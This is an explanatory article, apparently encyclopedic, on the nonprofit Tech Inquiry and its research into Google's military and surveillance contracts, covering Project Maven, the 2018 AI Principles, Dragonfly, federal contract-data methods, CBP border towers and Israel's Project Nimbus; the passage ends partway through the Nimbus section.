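# Tech Inquiry and its reporting on Google's defense and surveillance contracts

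## Google's 2018 pledge and the founding of Tech Inquiry

Tech Inquiry is a small American nonprofit that investigates the work technology companies do for armies, intelligence agencies and police. Jack Poulson, a mathematician and former senior research scientist at Google, founded it in 2019 and became its executive director. In a sworn court statement, *Declaration of Jack Poulson*, Poulson (2024) describes its subject as the "intersection of surveillance and weapons companies with governments". The group gathers contract records, lobbying disclosures and documents that agencies release on request, and turns them into databases and reports for journalists and advocacy groups.

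Google is one of thousands of companies in those databases. It stands out because in June 2018 it published its AI Principles, which listed AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. The list remained in place until February 2025. Outsiders need to know what Google supplies to governments to check such a pledge, but Google's name is often missing from the contracts, including the one that led to the pledge.

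### Project Maven and its missing name

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's first job was to acquire software to identify vehicles, buildings, people and other objects, in as many as 38 categories. Google joined that September. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, telling colleagues that the whole deal was worth $25–30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She expected the budget to reach $250 million a year as the program grew. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, later told uneasy staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million.

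"The contract is not direct with Google but through a partner (ECS)," Black wrote. ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Northern Virginia, was the prime contractor because it signed with the Pentagon. Google was a subcontractor because it did part of the work for ECS. A reseller is a simpler kind of prime contractor that buys another company's standard product and sells it to an agency. ECS would have been a reseller if it had only passed along ordinary Google cloud capacity, but Google's own engineers were developing the software for Maven. In October 2017, a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use the software.

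The distinction matters because the US government records contract awards in the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), a public database that lists the agency, the company that signed, the sums involved and a short description of the work. For Maven, the company that signed was ECS. Poulson told Stewart (2020), in *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar*, that the federal procurement records of the Maven deal contain no mention of Google. He called such arrangements "purposefully obscured". The leaked emails partly support his claim. Google had negotiated terms that ruled out press releases without mutual consent, and Black assured colleagues that the Defense Department would say nothing about Google without the company's approval. It is less clear from the emails that anyone chose ECS for secrecy. ECS openly advertises that it has been Maven's "prime integrator"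 from the start.

Anyone can also request government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release what it holds unless a legal exemption applies. Black expected a FOIA request to reveal the Maven deal eventually and suggested that Google announce it first. But when a reporter for The Intercept (2019) requested records on Maven's use of Google technology, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld them all. It relied on a law that protects "critical infrastructure security information", which Congress defined largely in terms of things like pipelines and stores of explosives. Steven Aftergood, a specialist in government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that none of the pages could be released.

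The public learned about Maven from Google's employees. Word of the project spread on an internal mailing list in early 2018, and sources took it to the technology site Gizmodo. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, broke the story in March. Google told them that it was supplying programming tools from TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognize objects in unclassified data, and that the technology was "for non-offensive uses only". The Pentagon declined to name any contractor or subcontractor. On the same day, The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) reported that Google was working through ECS, and that the project aimed to help analysts better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State. Both descriptions can be true, because software that only flags objects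 for a person to look at can still contribute to a strike.

Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Their letter, which Global News printed, began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." It asked him to cancel Maven and, as Fortune (2018) reported, to adopt a clear policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". More than 3,000 people had signed by April and more than 4,000 by the start of June. About a dozen employees resigned. On June 1 Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract expire in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

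Google's exit from Maven was not quite complete. Shortly before the contract ended, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform". Walker specified that this meant basic computing, not Google's AI services, and an internal ethics review had approved the new vendor.

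### The AI Principles and JEDI

Google published the AI Principles on June 7, 2018, less than a week after Greene's announcement. Pichai presented them as "concrete standards" that would govern research, products and business decisions. There are seven objectives. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy design principles, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be made available for uses that accord with these principles. After the objectives comes the list that made the news, four areas in which Google would not "design or deploy" AI:

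1. "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm." Where Google saw a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and then with safety constraints.
2. Weapons, and any other technology with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly facilitating their injury.
3. Technologies that collect or use information for surveillance in breach of "internationally accepted norms".
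4. Technologies with a purpose that goes against "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The pledge's scope depends heavily on its qualifying words. The second item covers weapons, but its test for other technologies is their "principal purpose or implementation", and a general tool that an army happens to use for targeting could pass. Even Maven is arguable. Google could have said that the main purpose of labeling objects in video is to save analysts time, and a critic could have answered that finding targets directly facilitates injury. The third item is looser still, because Google did not say which norms it meant or who would decide whether a customer had violated them. A kind of surveillance that many governments practice might count as accepted. The first item includes an exception, and Google decides whether it applies.

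Under the seventh objective, Google would also consider, when judging likely uses, whether it was "providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions". It would therefore treat a standard cloud service differently from a custom-built drone program, the same distinction Walker drew over Maven the following year. On the day the principles came out, Kelleher (2018) called the pledge "vague" in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, a description that fits the surveillance item better than the one on weapons.

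Google's 2018 pledge still allowed military work. Pichai wrote that the company would continue to work with governments and armed forces "in many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He added that Google would actively look for more such work.

The first big test came within months, over the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon plan to put a large part of its computing into a single cloud under a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google had wanted the contract, and in the 2017 emails its executives had described Maven as "directly related" to a cloud contract of this size. In October 2018 the company announced that it would not bid. Google said it "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles and that parts of the contract were beyond its government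 certifications, according to *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*, a Washington Post story reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. Firstpost reported that Google had provisional approval to handle government data at the "moderate" security level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances.

Google also said that it would have bid for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed several vendors, so it was not refusing military cloud work in principle. In *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Poulson (2020) concluded from the missing certifications, and from the near-certainty that Amazon or Microsoft would win, that Google was mostly "limiting embarrassment from a loss". This is an inference, unsupported by any internal document. Google's wish to bid for portions is consistent with his reading, but it is also consistent with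 Google wanting to choose the parts its principles allowed.

### Dragonfly

Poulson had taken no part in the Maven protest. He explained to Lucas Maaser of the International Peace Bureau that he had recently left academia, where he had already fought one dispute over public research money that ended up in private intellectual property, and that he wanted to keep his career. Maven did worry him, according to *Jack Poulson*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, but it was not why he left Google.

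Poulson left Google over Dragonfly, a censored search engine that the company was secretly developing for China. Google had launched an earlier censored service there in 2006 and closed it in 2010, citing censorship and the hacking of Gmail accounts. The Intercept revealed Dragonfly on August 1, 2018. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about the project. Poulson was not one of them, although he worked on search accuracy, including how the system handled queries from different countries.

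After the story broke, employees looked through the company's source code themselves. Most Google engineers can read most of it, and although the Dragonfly team had restricted access to much of its work, some was still visible. In an essay for The Intercept (2018), Poulson described what he and his colleagues were sharing: a blacklist of search terms that included "human rights" and "Nobel prize", and code to show Chinese air quality data only from an unnamed source in Beijing. Dragonfly also tied searches to users' phone numbers, which would have made it easy to find out who had searched for what.

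Poulson pressed his managers for an official response. After a company-wide meeting passed without one, he circulated his resignation letter on August 20 on an internal network that most employees could read. Shortly before he left, he met Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, who argued that the censorship would affect only a small number of queries and compared Chinese surveillance to the secret warrants issued under American foreign intelligence law. Poulson's last day was August 31. He told The Intercept (2018) that he believed about five employees had resigned over Dragonfly. He objected to the project's censorship and to the storage of user data in mainland China, where the security agencies could access it. He also argued that the project violated the fourth of Google's principles, on human rights, which was less than three months old when he left.

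He had meant to raise his concerns only inside Google, but the company's silence toward human rights groups helped change his mind, BuzzFeed News reported in *Google Employees Are Quitting Over The Company's Secretive China Search Project*. In September he wrote to US senators that some employees may have "actively subverted" an internal privacy review of Dragonfly, according to The Intercept (2018). Google told the Senate in July 2019 that it had terminated the project.

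More than 1,400 employees had meanwhile signed a letter about Dragonfly that included the line "Google employees need to know what we're building". Poulson's work on search, for example, could have ended up in Dragonfly without anyone telling him.

### Tech Inquiry's people, aims and money

The resignation brought Poulson invitations to confidential meetings between technology executives and senior defense and intelligence officials, who saw him as the voice of engineers opposed to weapons work. Fast Company reported this in a profile reposted by ACRE, an advocacy group that has worked with Tech Inquiry. Poulson doubted that he had changed any official's mind, but he learned who attended such meetings and what ties the companies had to the agencies. He told Maaser he also came away with the impression that the senior officials cared less about human rights than about keeping American technology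 companies close to the military.

Poulson formed Tech Inquiry with four others in the summer of 2019 to expose those ties. He had not quit over a weapons contract, but two of his co-founders had left their jobs over drones. Laura Nolan had resigned from Google over Maven, and Liz O'Sullivan had left Clarifai, an AI company, over its work on drone surveillance. Irene Knapp also came from Google, and Shauna Gordon-McKeon was a technology consultant who wrote open-source software to help groups govern themselves.

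The founders favored limits on military technology and on Silicon Valley's role in developing it. Poulson thinks that Google's move toward weapons work deserves close attention and that its employees "should have a voice in whether that work is performed", which they can hardly have if they do not know about the work. He concedes that a group that began in advocacy never becomes fully neutral, but says that he now tries to state the facts without commentary. Readers can check any finding that rests on a public contract record against the record itself, without relying on his neutrality.

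Tech Inquiry has always been short of money, and it takes none from corporations or from foundations linked to technology billionaires. At the time of the profile, its most common income was $50 a month from individual supporters, everyone worked as a volunteer, and it had only just raised enough to pay for one part-time position. A paid research project for UNI Global, a labor union federation, with funding from Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, was about to help. LittleSis, a database of ties between organizations, also lists a whistleblower support group as a donor and the Communications Workers of America, a large union, as a client. In 2020 the group could not afford $500 a month to host a full copy of the federal contract database online, so Poulson kept one on a private workstation and put extracts on the website. The group's work has since expanded to cover contracting records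 from more than 30 countries allied with the United States, according to Disruption Network Institute's *Surveilling the Surveillance Industry*. Since April 2023 Poulson has also written a newsletter in a personal capacity.

For at least its first year, the group mostly talked to journalists and tried to draw attention to issues its members already knew about, an approach Poulson described to Maaser as "about as Luddite as you could be." Then it sent the Pentagon a large number of FOIA requests about Silicon Valley's role in military modernization. The responses were slow and heavily redacted, and often never came. The group also found that writing a good request for a contract required being familiar with FPDS. So Poulson began to study the procurement data itself, and he published the first results in July 2020.

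## What federal contract data showed about Google, 2020 to 2022

After Google left Project Maven, critics including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several corporate executives accused it of abandoning the military, in words as strong as "treasonous". They saw Google as part of a wider split between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon. In the July 2020 report, Poulson checked that claim against contract records. Using the FPDS awards that agencies had signed or changed between the start of 2016 and July 4, 2020, he ranked technology companies as suppliers to 26 agencies, including the Army, the FBI and the State Department.

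### How the rankings worked

The raw data needed a lot of cleaning. Contracting officers misspell company names (one record has "microsoftcorporation"), and defense companies keep merging, splitting and renaming themselves. In 2013 the contractor SAIC spun off part of its business, gave the new company the name SAIC and renamed itself Leidos. Poulson needed more than 60 company ID numbers to tell which of the two had won an award. He wrote over 9,000 rules for company names and more than 650 for agency names, and he linked about 5,000 subsidiaries to their parents. A program could then add up everything a company and its subsidiaries had won from a given agency.

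Adding up the money is hard because each award has three values. The obligated amount is what the agency has committed to pay so far. The current value includes the options the agency has already exercised, and the potential value is the most it could pay if it exercised all of them. In a consistent record, each value is no smaller than the one before it, but the differences can be very large.

Poulson's example is JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract that Google had declined to bid for. Microsoft won it in October 2019. The FPDS record of the award lists an obligated amount of $0 and a potential value of $10 billion. An order placed under the contract lists $1 million for all three values, which matches the minimum the Pentagon had guaranteed the winner. So anyone adding up Microsoft's military income could count JEDI as $0, $1 million or $10 billion. A few other Pentagon contracts list zero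 for the lower values and almost exactly $1 trillion for the potential value.

Poulson called it a "serious, qualitative mistake" to treat any one of the three contract values as representative. He ranked each agency's vendors by each value and kept each company's best rank. At US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs the surveillance towers on the border with Mexico, IBM came 2nd by obligated amount, 3rd by current value and 19th by potential value, so he ranked it 2nd.

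A single implausible figure distorts a ranking less than a sum, but keeping the best of three ranks favors companies that hold contracts with large unused spending ceilings. Microsoft's second place at the Defense Information Systems Agency came entirely from JEDI, which the Pentagon canceled a year after the report. The underlying records are also poor. Poulson cites a 2017 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that less than one percent of awards were fully consistent. The Defense Department's awards reach FPDS about 90 days late, so the latest military contracts were missing.

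### Google's contracts through resellers

Google barely appeared in the direct contracts. It ranked at only 7 of the 26 agencies, from 255th to 76,708th. But direct contracts leave out sales through resellers, which handled almost all of Amazon's cloud business with the military, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

Poulson therefore added a second step for some companies, including Google. He searched the award descriptions for the company's name or its main products, read the matches and removed the irrelevant ones. For each remaining award, he estimated what share of the money reached the technology company and added that share of the award's value to the company's direct total. He then ranked the companies again. The added awards are prime contracts with other companies, mostly resellers, although the report calls them "subcontracts".

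| Company | Search terms | Awards kept | Agencies with a rank, direct contracts only | Agencies with a rank, resellers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "google" | 384 | 7 | 18 |
| Amazon | "amazon", "aws", "govcloud" | 477 | 15 | 21 |
| Microsoft | "microsoft", "azure", "windows licenses", "windows server" | 6,860 | 22 | 22 |

Resellers raised the number of agencies Google supplied from 7 to 18, but it remained a small supplier. Its best rank rose to 123rd, and it ranked below 1,000th in ten of the 18 agencies. Amazon had only 93 more awards than Google but ranked 7th in one agency, so the number of awards is a poor indicator of their total value.

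The records only sometimes indicate what the agencies bought, and none of the purchases described here resembles Maven. Google entered the FBI's top 500 contractors by supplying Google Apps for Government, a version of its office software certified under federal security rules. The US Agency for Global Media, which oversees the government's foreign broadcasters, bought advertising, as did the State Department on a smaller scale. *Militaries, Intelligence Agencies, and Law Enforcement Dominate U.S. and U.K. Government Purchasing* (Poulson, 2022) lists some older purchases. The National Security Agency paid Google $2.08 million in 2003 for a machine to search its internal files, according to a contract that the journalist Russell Carollo obtained. The FBI later spent $321,000 on Google Earth software through DLT Solutions, one of Google's main resellers.

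That is weak evidence that there was no such work, because the search could easily have missed it. A search for "google" cannot find an award that leaves out the name, as the Maven record did. ECS Federal, the prime contractor through which Google worked on Maven, is among Amazon's main intermediaries in the 2020 report but not among Google's main resellers, which are the Daston Corporation, DLT Solutions, Eyak Technology and Dnutch Associates. Poulson also searched for several Microsoft and Amazon product names but for none of Google's, so he would also have missed an award that mentioned only "G Suite".

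The count of 384 is also a little too high. Poulson kept a small percentage of awards that merely mention Google and gave them a share of zero. Eyak seems to be on the list because of Google products it supplied to the Army in 2009, so the count apparently covers earlier years than the rankings do.

Even a correct match shows only that an agency bought something from Google. The contract itself usually describes what the agency did with the purchase, but someone has to request a copy, as Poulson did for a CBP order of Google's cloud services.

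### Google and the charge of abandoning the military

Poulson had resigned from Google in protest two years earlier, but his report defended the company against its military critics. He concluded that the weapons and intelligence community had "dramatically overreacted to a prominent tech company democratically deciding" not to contribute to weapons. The rankings are good evidence that Silicon Valley as a whole had not deserted the Pentagon, since Hewlett Packard and its offshoots, IBM, Microsoft and Dell were all large suppliers.

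The federal contract data are much less conclusive about Google. Poulson lists Facebook, Apple and Twitter as well-known companies that seemed to stay out of major military and police contracts. He also lists ten technology companies with significant government roles, and Google is on neither list. He judged that Google supported the Pentagon's cloud and cybersecurity "while avoiding direct contributions to weapons systems".

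He based this mostly on evidence from outside the rankings. In May 2020 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, had given Google Cloud a contract for secure cloud management. Google had recently hired the executive director of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had chaired that board and a national commission on AI. This is good evidence that Google wanted military business. The claim that it avoided weapons work is harder to support because the same records had not shown its work on Maven.

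The press mostly treated the report as news of hidden work. On the radio program Marketplace, Stewart presented it as a sign that large technology companies did far more for the military and police than people had realized, and gave Microsoft's total as more than 5,000 subcontracts. That total is less dramatic than it sounds, because only 443 of the 6,860 Microsoft awards in the report were for cloud services. Stewart also said that Google had mostly stayed out of such contracts until then, but had made a new push for defense work that week. *Is there really a Silicon Valley/Military divide?* (2020), from the defense procurement specialists at Acquisition Talk, recommended reading the whole report. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, later cited Poulson's work as showing that people had long exaggerated the divide between Silicon Valley and the military.

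### The online explorer

Alongside the 2020 report, Tech Inquiry released its contract explorer, a free website for looking up companies' federal contracts and lobbying. It covered more than 100,000 companies at launch. The site also suggests similar contractors. For each vendor, a program measures how often the name appears with particular words and agencies in the award records, condenses the results into 150 numbers, and lists the vendors whose numbers are closest. For Cellebrite, which sells tools for breaking into phones, the five closest matches out of more than 130,000 companies were its parent and four other forensics firms. The method works less well for Google because Google signs few federal contracts directly.

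Other researchers soon used Tech Inquiry's data in a separate September 2021 report, according to an AFP story carried by SpaceWar. The report found that Amazon had signed nearly five times as many federal contracts and subcontracts in 2019 as in 2015, and Microsoft eight times as many. The five Big Tech companies had not responded to AFP's request for comment by publication.

### Mapping Maven's subcontractors

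The 2020 method could not find a subcontractor unless the prime contract's description named it. Poulson (2021), in *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)*, therefore added subcontract data from USASpending.gov, the government's public spending website, which publishes prime contractors' reports of their subcontractors. One of his examples is smileML, a company that sells emotion-recognition software. It received $235,000 from a BAE Systems subsidiary for work on a surveillance contract with US Special Operations Command. No prime contract's description mentioned smileML, so the earlier search would have missed the subcontract.

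At the same time, the explorer expanded to include contracts and lobbying from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The "publicly available information" in the title is a military term for material such as social media posts and the phone location data that brokers sell.

Poulson used the subcontract data to map who worked for ECS Federal on three Maven contracts, code-named Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche, which went well beyond drone video. *Data Fusion, "Publicly Available Information", and Project Maven* (Poulson, 2022) reports that Kubera included facial recognition by Clarifai, analysis of captured enemy material and software to read radar images. Pavement involved satellite imagery, sound recognition, connecting Maven to Amazon's cloud for secret data and installing a data center at an air base in Kuwait. Avalanche partly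 involved combining public and commercial data. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* puts Pavement's value at $142 million and covers the later deletion of the contract's record.

Microsoft was the largest subcontractor, as Poulson wrote in The American Prospect. According to his September 2022 report, Microsoft had $19.2 million under Kubera and $12.4 million under Pavement, and Amazon had about $19.2 million across the three contracts. Microsoft's total was about twice the $15 million that Google's sales team had expected from its own Maven deal. The protests at Google had made Maven famous, but these two competitors, among Google's largest, did more of the later work and received far less public attention for it.

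Google does not appear in the subcontract data, although the Pentagon had confirmed the company's role in Maven. Poulson found a subcontract with Carahsoft, a reseller that carries Google products, for the analysis of training data and an algorithm to detect objects in images. That work resembles what Google was building, but Carahsoft sells for many companies, and nothing in the record ties this algorithm to Google.

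A government report partly confirmed the map four months later, in January 2022. The DoD Inspector General (2022) evaluated how well the Army and the Maven team had monitored the program's contracts. The evaluation covered three ECS contracts from September 2018 to February 2020, code-named Kubera, Pavement and Bronze, as Poulson pointed out in his slides. Kubera and Pavement are also in his map, but Bronze is not. The map's third contract, Avalanche, began after the period under review.

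The American Prospect article also says that two of Maven's subcontractors, Rebellion Defense and Orbital Insight, had continued with backing from Google's parent company, Alphabet, and from Schmidt. Details in the 2022 report suggest a weaker link to Google. Google's venture capital arm led an investment round in Orbital Insight, which analyzes satellite images. For Rebellion Defense, the report names only Schmidt, as an investor and board member. Alphabet could profit if such companies did well, but owning a stake is different from building AI for Maven, and the AI Principles covered only AI that Google itself would "design or deploy".

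### The $4.3 billion estimate

In September 2022 Poulson moved from ranking companies to estimating dollars. He put US federal awards since the start of 2018 at $13.5 billion for Microsoft, $10.2 billion for Amazon and $4.26 billion for Alphabet. Alphabet's figure looks very different from the small supplier of the 2020 rankings. Nearly all of it comes from two contracts:

- **Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E)**, a CIA-run cloud contract for the intelligence agencies. The CIA had put its value at "tens of billions" of dollars. Poulson took that to mean $10 billion and divided it equally among the five reported winners, which gave Google $2 billion.
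- **Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC)**, the Pentagon's replacement for JEDI, with a ceiling of $9 billion. He divided this equally among the four companies invited to bid, which gave Google $2.25 billion.

Together they account for $4.25 billion of the $4.26 billion. The rest of Google's federal business comes to about $10 million, which fits the 2020 rankings much better.

Neither figure measures what Google earned. C2E is secret and does not appear in the public databases, and Poulson relied on press reports to identify its winners. The contract reportedly runs for 15 years, but the total for 2018 to 2022 includes its entire assumed value. The Pentagon did not award JWCC until December 2022, when Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon all won a share (Copp and O'Brien, 2022). Poulson had guessed the winners correctly, but the $9 billion was still a ceiling and the equal split still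 an assumption.

Poulson acknowledged most of this. He wrote that his estimate for Alphabet was especially volatile, and that he would guess Amazon got more of C2E than Google but had no evidence for any particular split. For most unfinished contracts, he took the midpoint between the amount obligated and the ceiling. Applying that more cautious method to C2E and JWCC, which had no public obligations, would have cut Google's total roughly in half. But $10 billion is a low reading of "tens of billions", so the true value of C2E could be much higher.

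The 2022 report also tentatively connects Google to a weapon. Poulson had obtained the Army's contract with BAE Systems for an armed vehicle that can operate without a crew, along with slides that mention the program's use of Cloud One, an Air Force service through which military programs can buy cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. He inferred that all three companies appeared to be supporting "weaponized unmanned tanks". But a program can use Cloud One without using all three companies, so the slides' mention of it does not establish that any of the work ran on Google's servers.

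The qualifications were dropped as the $4.3 billion figure spread. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, wrote that the three companies "were awarded approximately $28 billion from 2018 to 2022", including $4.3 billion for Alphabet. In an executive summary for the project, Gonzalez gave the total as "at least $28 billion" from military and intelligence agencies and said the actual value was probably much higher. For Alphabet, "at least" is unjustified because the true figure could be well below $4.3 billion.

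## Google's cloud in border surveillance and in Israel's government contract

Tech Inquiry obtained a CBP contract for Google's cloud that mentions cameras on border surveillance towers. Poulson also located training materials for Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Both customers were mainly buying Google's standard cloud, not custom software like Google's work for Maven. Whether Google broke its pledge therefore depends partly on whether the AI Principles applied to cloud customers.

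### The CBP contract

In August 2019, a year before the contract, some Google employees called on the company to promise publicly not to work with US immigration authorities, as De Vynck (2019) reported in *Google Employees Demand That the Company Avoids Working for U.S. Border Agencies*. CBP had announced that it was looking for cloud suppliers. Whoever won CBP's contract would be "facilitating its human rights abuses", the employees wrote in a post quoted in Truthdig's *Google Employees Protest Proposed Contract With ICE, CBP*. More than 1,000 employees eventually signed.

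CBP was probably a Google customer already. *CBP Google Cloud Contract 2019* (tribecca, 2020) is a June 2020 request by a user of the public records website MuckRock for a contract between CBP and Thundercat Technology, a reseller in Virginia. The contract had started in May 2019, and its description, "GOOGLE CLOUD LICENSES", does not explain its purpose.

Tech Inquiry obtained a newer contract through its own FOIA request, and The Intercept reported on it in October 2020. CBP had accepted the proposal that August, again through Thundercat. The Google services were for the agency's innovation team, INVNT, which was working on a "virtual" border wall of towers, drones and sensors.

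According to the contract's statement of work, INVNT would use Google Cloud for "innovation projects" involving internet-connected devices, language processing, translation, an "Andril" image camera and "any other future looking project for CBP". CBP confirmed that "Andril" was a misspelling of Anduril, the defense start-up that makes the towers. The stated reason for choosing Google was its "unique product features", mainly its AI services. One of these services, AI Platform, lets customers train models on their own data.

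Anduril's towers carry cameras, radar and other sensors on an 80-foot pole. The company's Lattice software flags people and vehicles in the images, and border agents receive their location. According to a 2018 Wired profile that The Intercept cites, a tower at one test site helped agents catch 55 people in ten weeks, 39 of them in cases that did not involve drugs. By 2020 the tower program was reportedly worth $250 million.

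The contract does not specify what Google's cloud would do with Anduril's images. Lattice could already recognize some objects, so CBP may have wanted Google's AI to improve on that, or only somewhere to store the pictures. The Intercept pointed to Vision AI, a Google product that detects people and objects in images, but relied on Google's advertising for its account of what the product could do. Two years later, The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022) described the same deal with more certainty, stating that CBP had "tapped Google Cloud to process imagery" from its towers. The 2020 documents show only that CBP listed the cameras among possible projects.

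Google declined to comment on the story, but its employees asked about it at a staff meeting. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told them Google had no projects "associated with immigration enforcement at the southern border". He said the statement of work contained "a lengthy list of programs the agency may be testing", and that CBP had confirmed to Google that it was "not testing our products for those purposes". CNBC obtained a transcript, which Google confirmed was accurate, according to the excerpt in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian tells employees it isn’t helping*.

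Kurian's account is compatible with the contract. A list that ends with "any other future looking project" looks more like broad permission than a plan, and CBP could have signed it without ever connecting an Anduril camera to Google's servers. But Kurian was relaying CBP's assurance, and the words in the transcript cover only what CBP was testing at the time. Jacinta Gonzalez of Mijente, a group that opposed the administration's border policies, wanted Google to investigate for itself. "We simply cannot take CBP's word for it," she said in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google defends CBP work after employees question contract*.

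### Video from the Arizona towers

In April 2025, a different set of documents showed a much clearer role for Google's cloud. The Intercept's *Google Is Helping the Trump Administration Deploy AI Along the Mexican Border* described a CBP plan to modernize 50 towers, with up to 100 cameras, at six sites in the Tucson Sector of Arizona. These were older towers from Elbit, an Israeli defense contractor, not Anduril's. The Intercept did not credit Tech Inquiry with the documents.

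Under the plan, software from IBM and the company Equitus would detect people and vehicles automatically, so that agents would not have to watch the screens constantly. The system would process 100 video streams at once and send "the resulting metadata and keyframes" (selected still images) to "CBP's Google Cloud", which would also run the Equitus software. A technical diagram shows CBP's Google environment, called MAGE, in the middle of the system.

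The Intercept concluded that every camera in the sector would apparently send data to Google's servers. The passages it quotes do not establish that Google would receive all the raw video, and they describe a plan rather than a working system. But serving as a hub for surveillance data is a much more definite role than appearing in a list of possible projects.

Jim Kelly, an executive in Google's public sector business, wrote in response that CBP had used Google Cloud "for work like translation", but that "in this case, Google Cloud is not on the contract". He added that customers and partners could buy Google's standard computing, storage and networking for their own use, "much like they might use a mobile network or run ...".

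The Intercept inferred that CBP was buying the service through a reseller. If so, Kelly's statement was accurate but did not show that Google was uninvolved, since Google had worked on the Pentagon's Project Maven without being on that contract either. The comparison with hardware is also weak. A company that sells a computer has no part in how the buyer then uses it, whereas a cloud customer depends on Google's machines every day, and The Intercept argued that Google could easily cut CBP off. The mobile network is a better comparison, because a phone company also provides a continuous service and few people hold it responsible for what its customers say.

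Google did not address Kurian's 2020 denial. The 2025 plan involved different towers and came more than four years later, so it does not prove that he was wrong at the time, but it does show that employees could not count on his assurance to last.

Google has since won a direct contract with CBP's parent, the Department of Homeland Security. In September 2026 the department awarded Google's public sector arm a cloud contract worth up to $875.6 million over up to five years, according to *Google Public Sector Lands $876M DHS Cumulus Cloud Contract* (Edwards, 2026). The whole department can use the contract. Edwards lists general services, such as software, infrastructure and training, none of them specific to the border. But if CBP orders cloud capacity for its towers under this contract, Google will not be able to say that it isn't a party to the contract.

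The towers will need more computing as more are built. The department plans to increase the number of towers from 830 to 2,300 by 2034, according to Gullo (2026), in *An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders*. Google's employees have continued to object. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026), more than 900 signed a petition in February 2026 asking the company to cut its ties with the department, and Google declined to comment.

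### The Nimbus training portal

Israel's Finance Ministry announced Nimbus in April 2021 as a cloud for "the government, the defense establishment and others". Very little else was public, and even most Google employees did not know which services the contract included.

American FOIA requests don't cover Israeli ministries, but Israel publishes some of its contracting documents. In these documents, Poulson found the address of an online training portal for Nimbus users that was open to anyone. He gave the address to The Intercept, which reviewed the portal's documents and videos and published its findings in July 2022.

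Google was offering Israel the full set of AI tools on its cloud. They could detect faces, sort images into categories, track objects and supposedly judge the emotion in pictures, speech and writing. Two of the products work quite differently:

- **Cloud Vision** is a ready-made model for analyzing images. Google had limited it to detecting that a picture contains a face, so it could not identify the person.
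- **AutoML** lets customers train a model on their own data for their own purpose. They can then download it and run it on a device that has no connection to Google's cloud.

The limit on Cloud Vision offers less protection than it seems to, because a customer with enough labeled photographs could try to train its own system with AutoML. Liz O'Sullivan, a Tech Inquiry co-founder, told The Intercept that downloaded models were the bigger worry. She said that even a phone could become a surveillance device, and that "Google may not even know it's happening."

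In one recorded webinar, someone asked whether Nimbus could process data to tell if a person was lying. The Google engineer replied, apparently joking, "I'm a bit scared to answer that question," and then said it could in principle. A colleague added that with the right data, a customer could train a model to estimate from a person's voice how likely they were to be lying. Researchers widely regard this kind of lie detection as junk science, and a Google employee who reviewed the materials said the answer should have been no.

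The portal is good evidence of what Israel could buy but much weaker evidence of how Israel used it. Some of the documents carried a logo combining Google's with the Israeli flag, but most were standard training materials that Google had used with other customers. The documents mentioned courses for particular agencies and gave the Ministry of Defense as an example, so Google evidently expected the ministry to use the service. They did not specify how any agency would use it and gave no example of a military operation. Google did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

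### Who sets the rules for Nimbus

Nimbus became the main cause of protest inside Google. In April 2024 employees held a sit-in of nearly ten hours at offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, as Fortune (2024) reported. Google fired 28 people. It defended the contract by saying that Nimbus ran on its ordinary commercial cloud, for ministries that had agreed to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Those terms ban uses that can cause death or serious harm.

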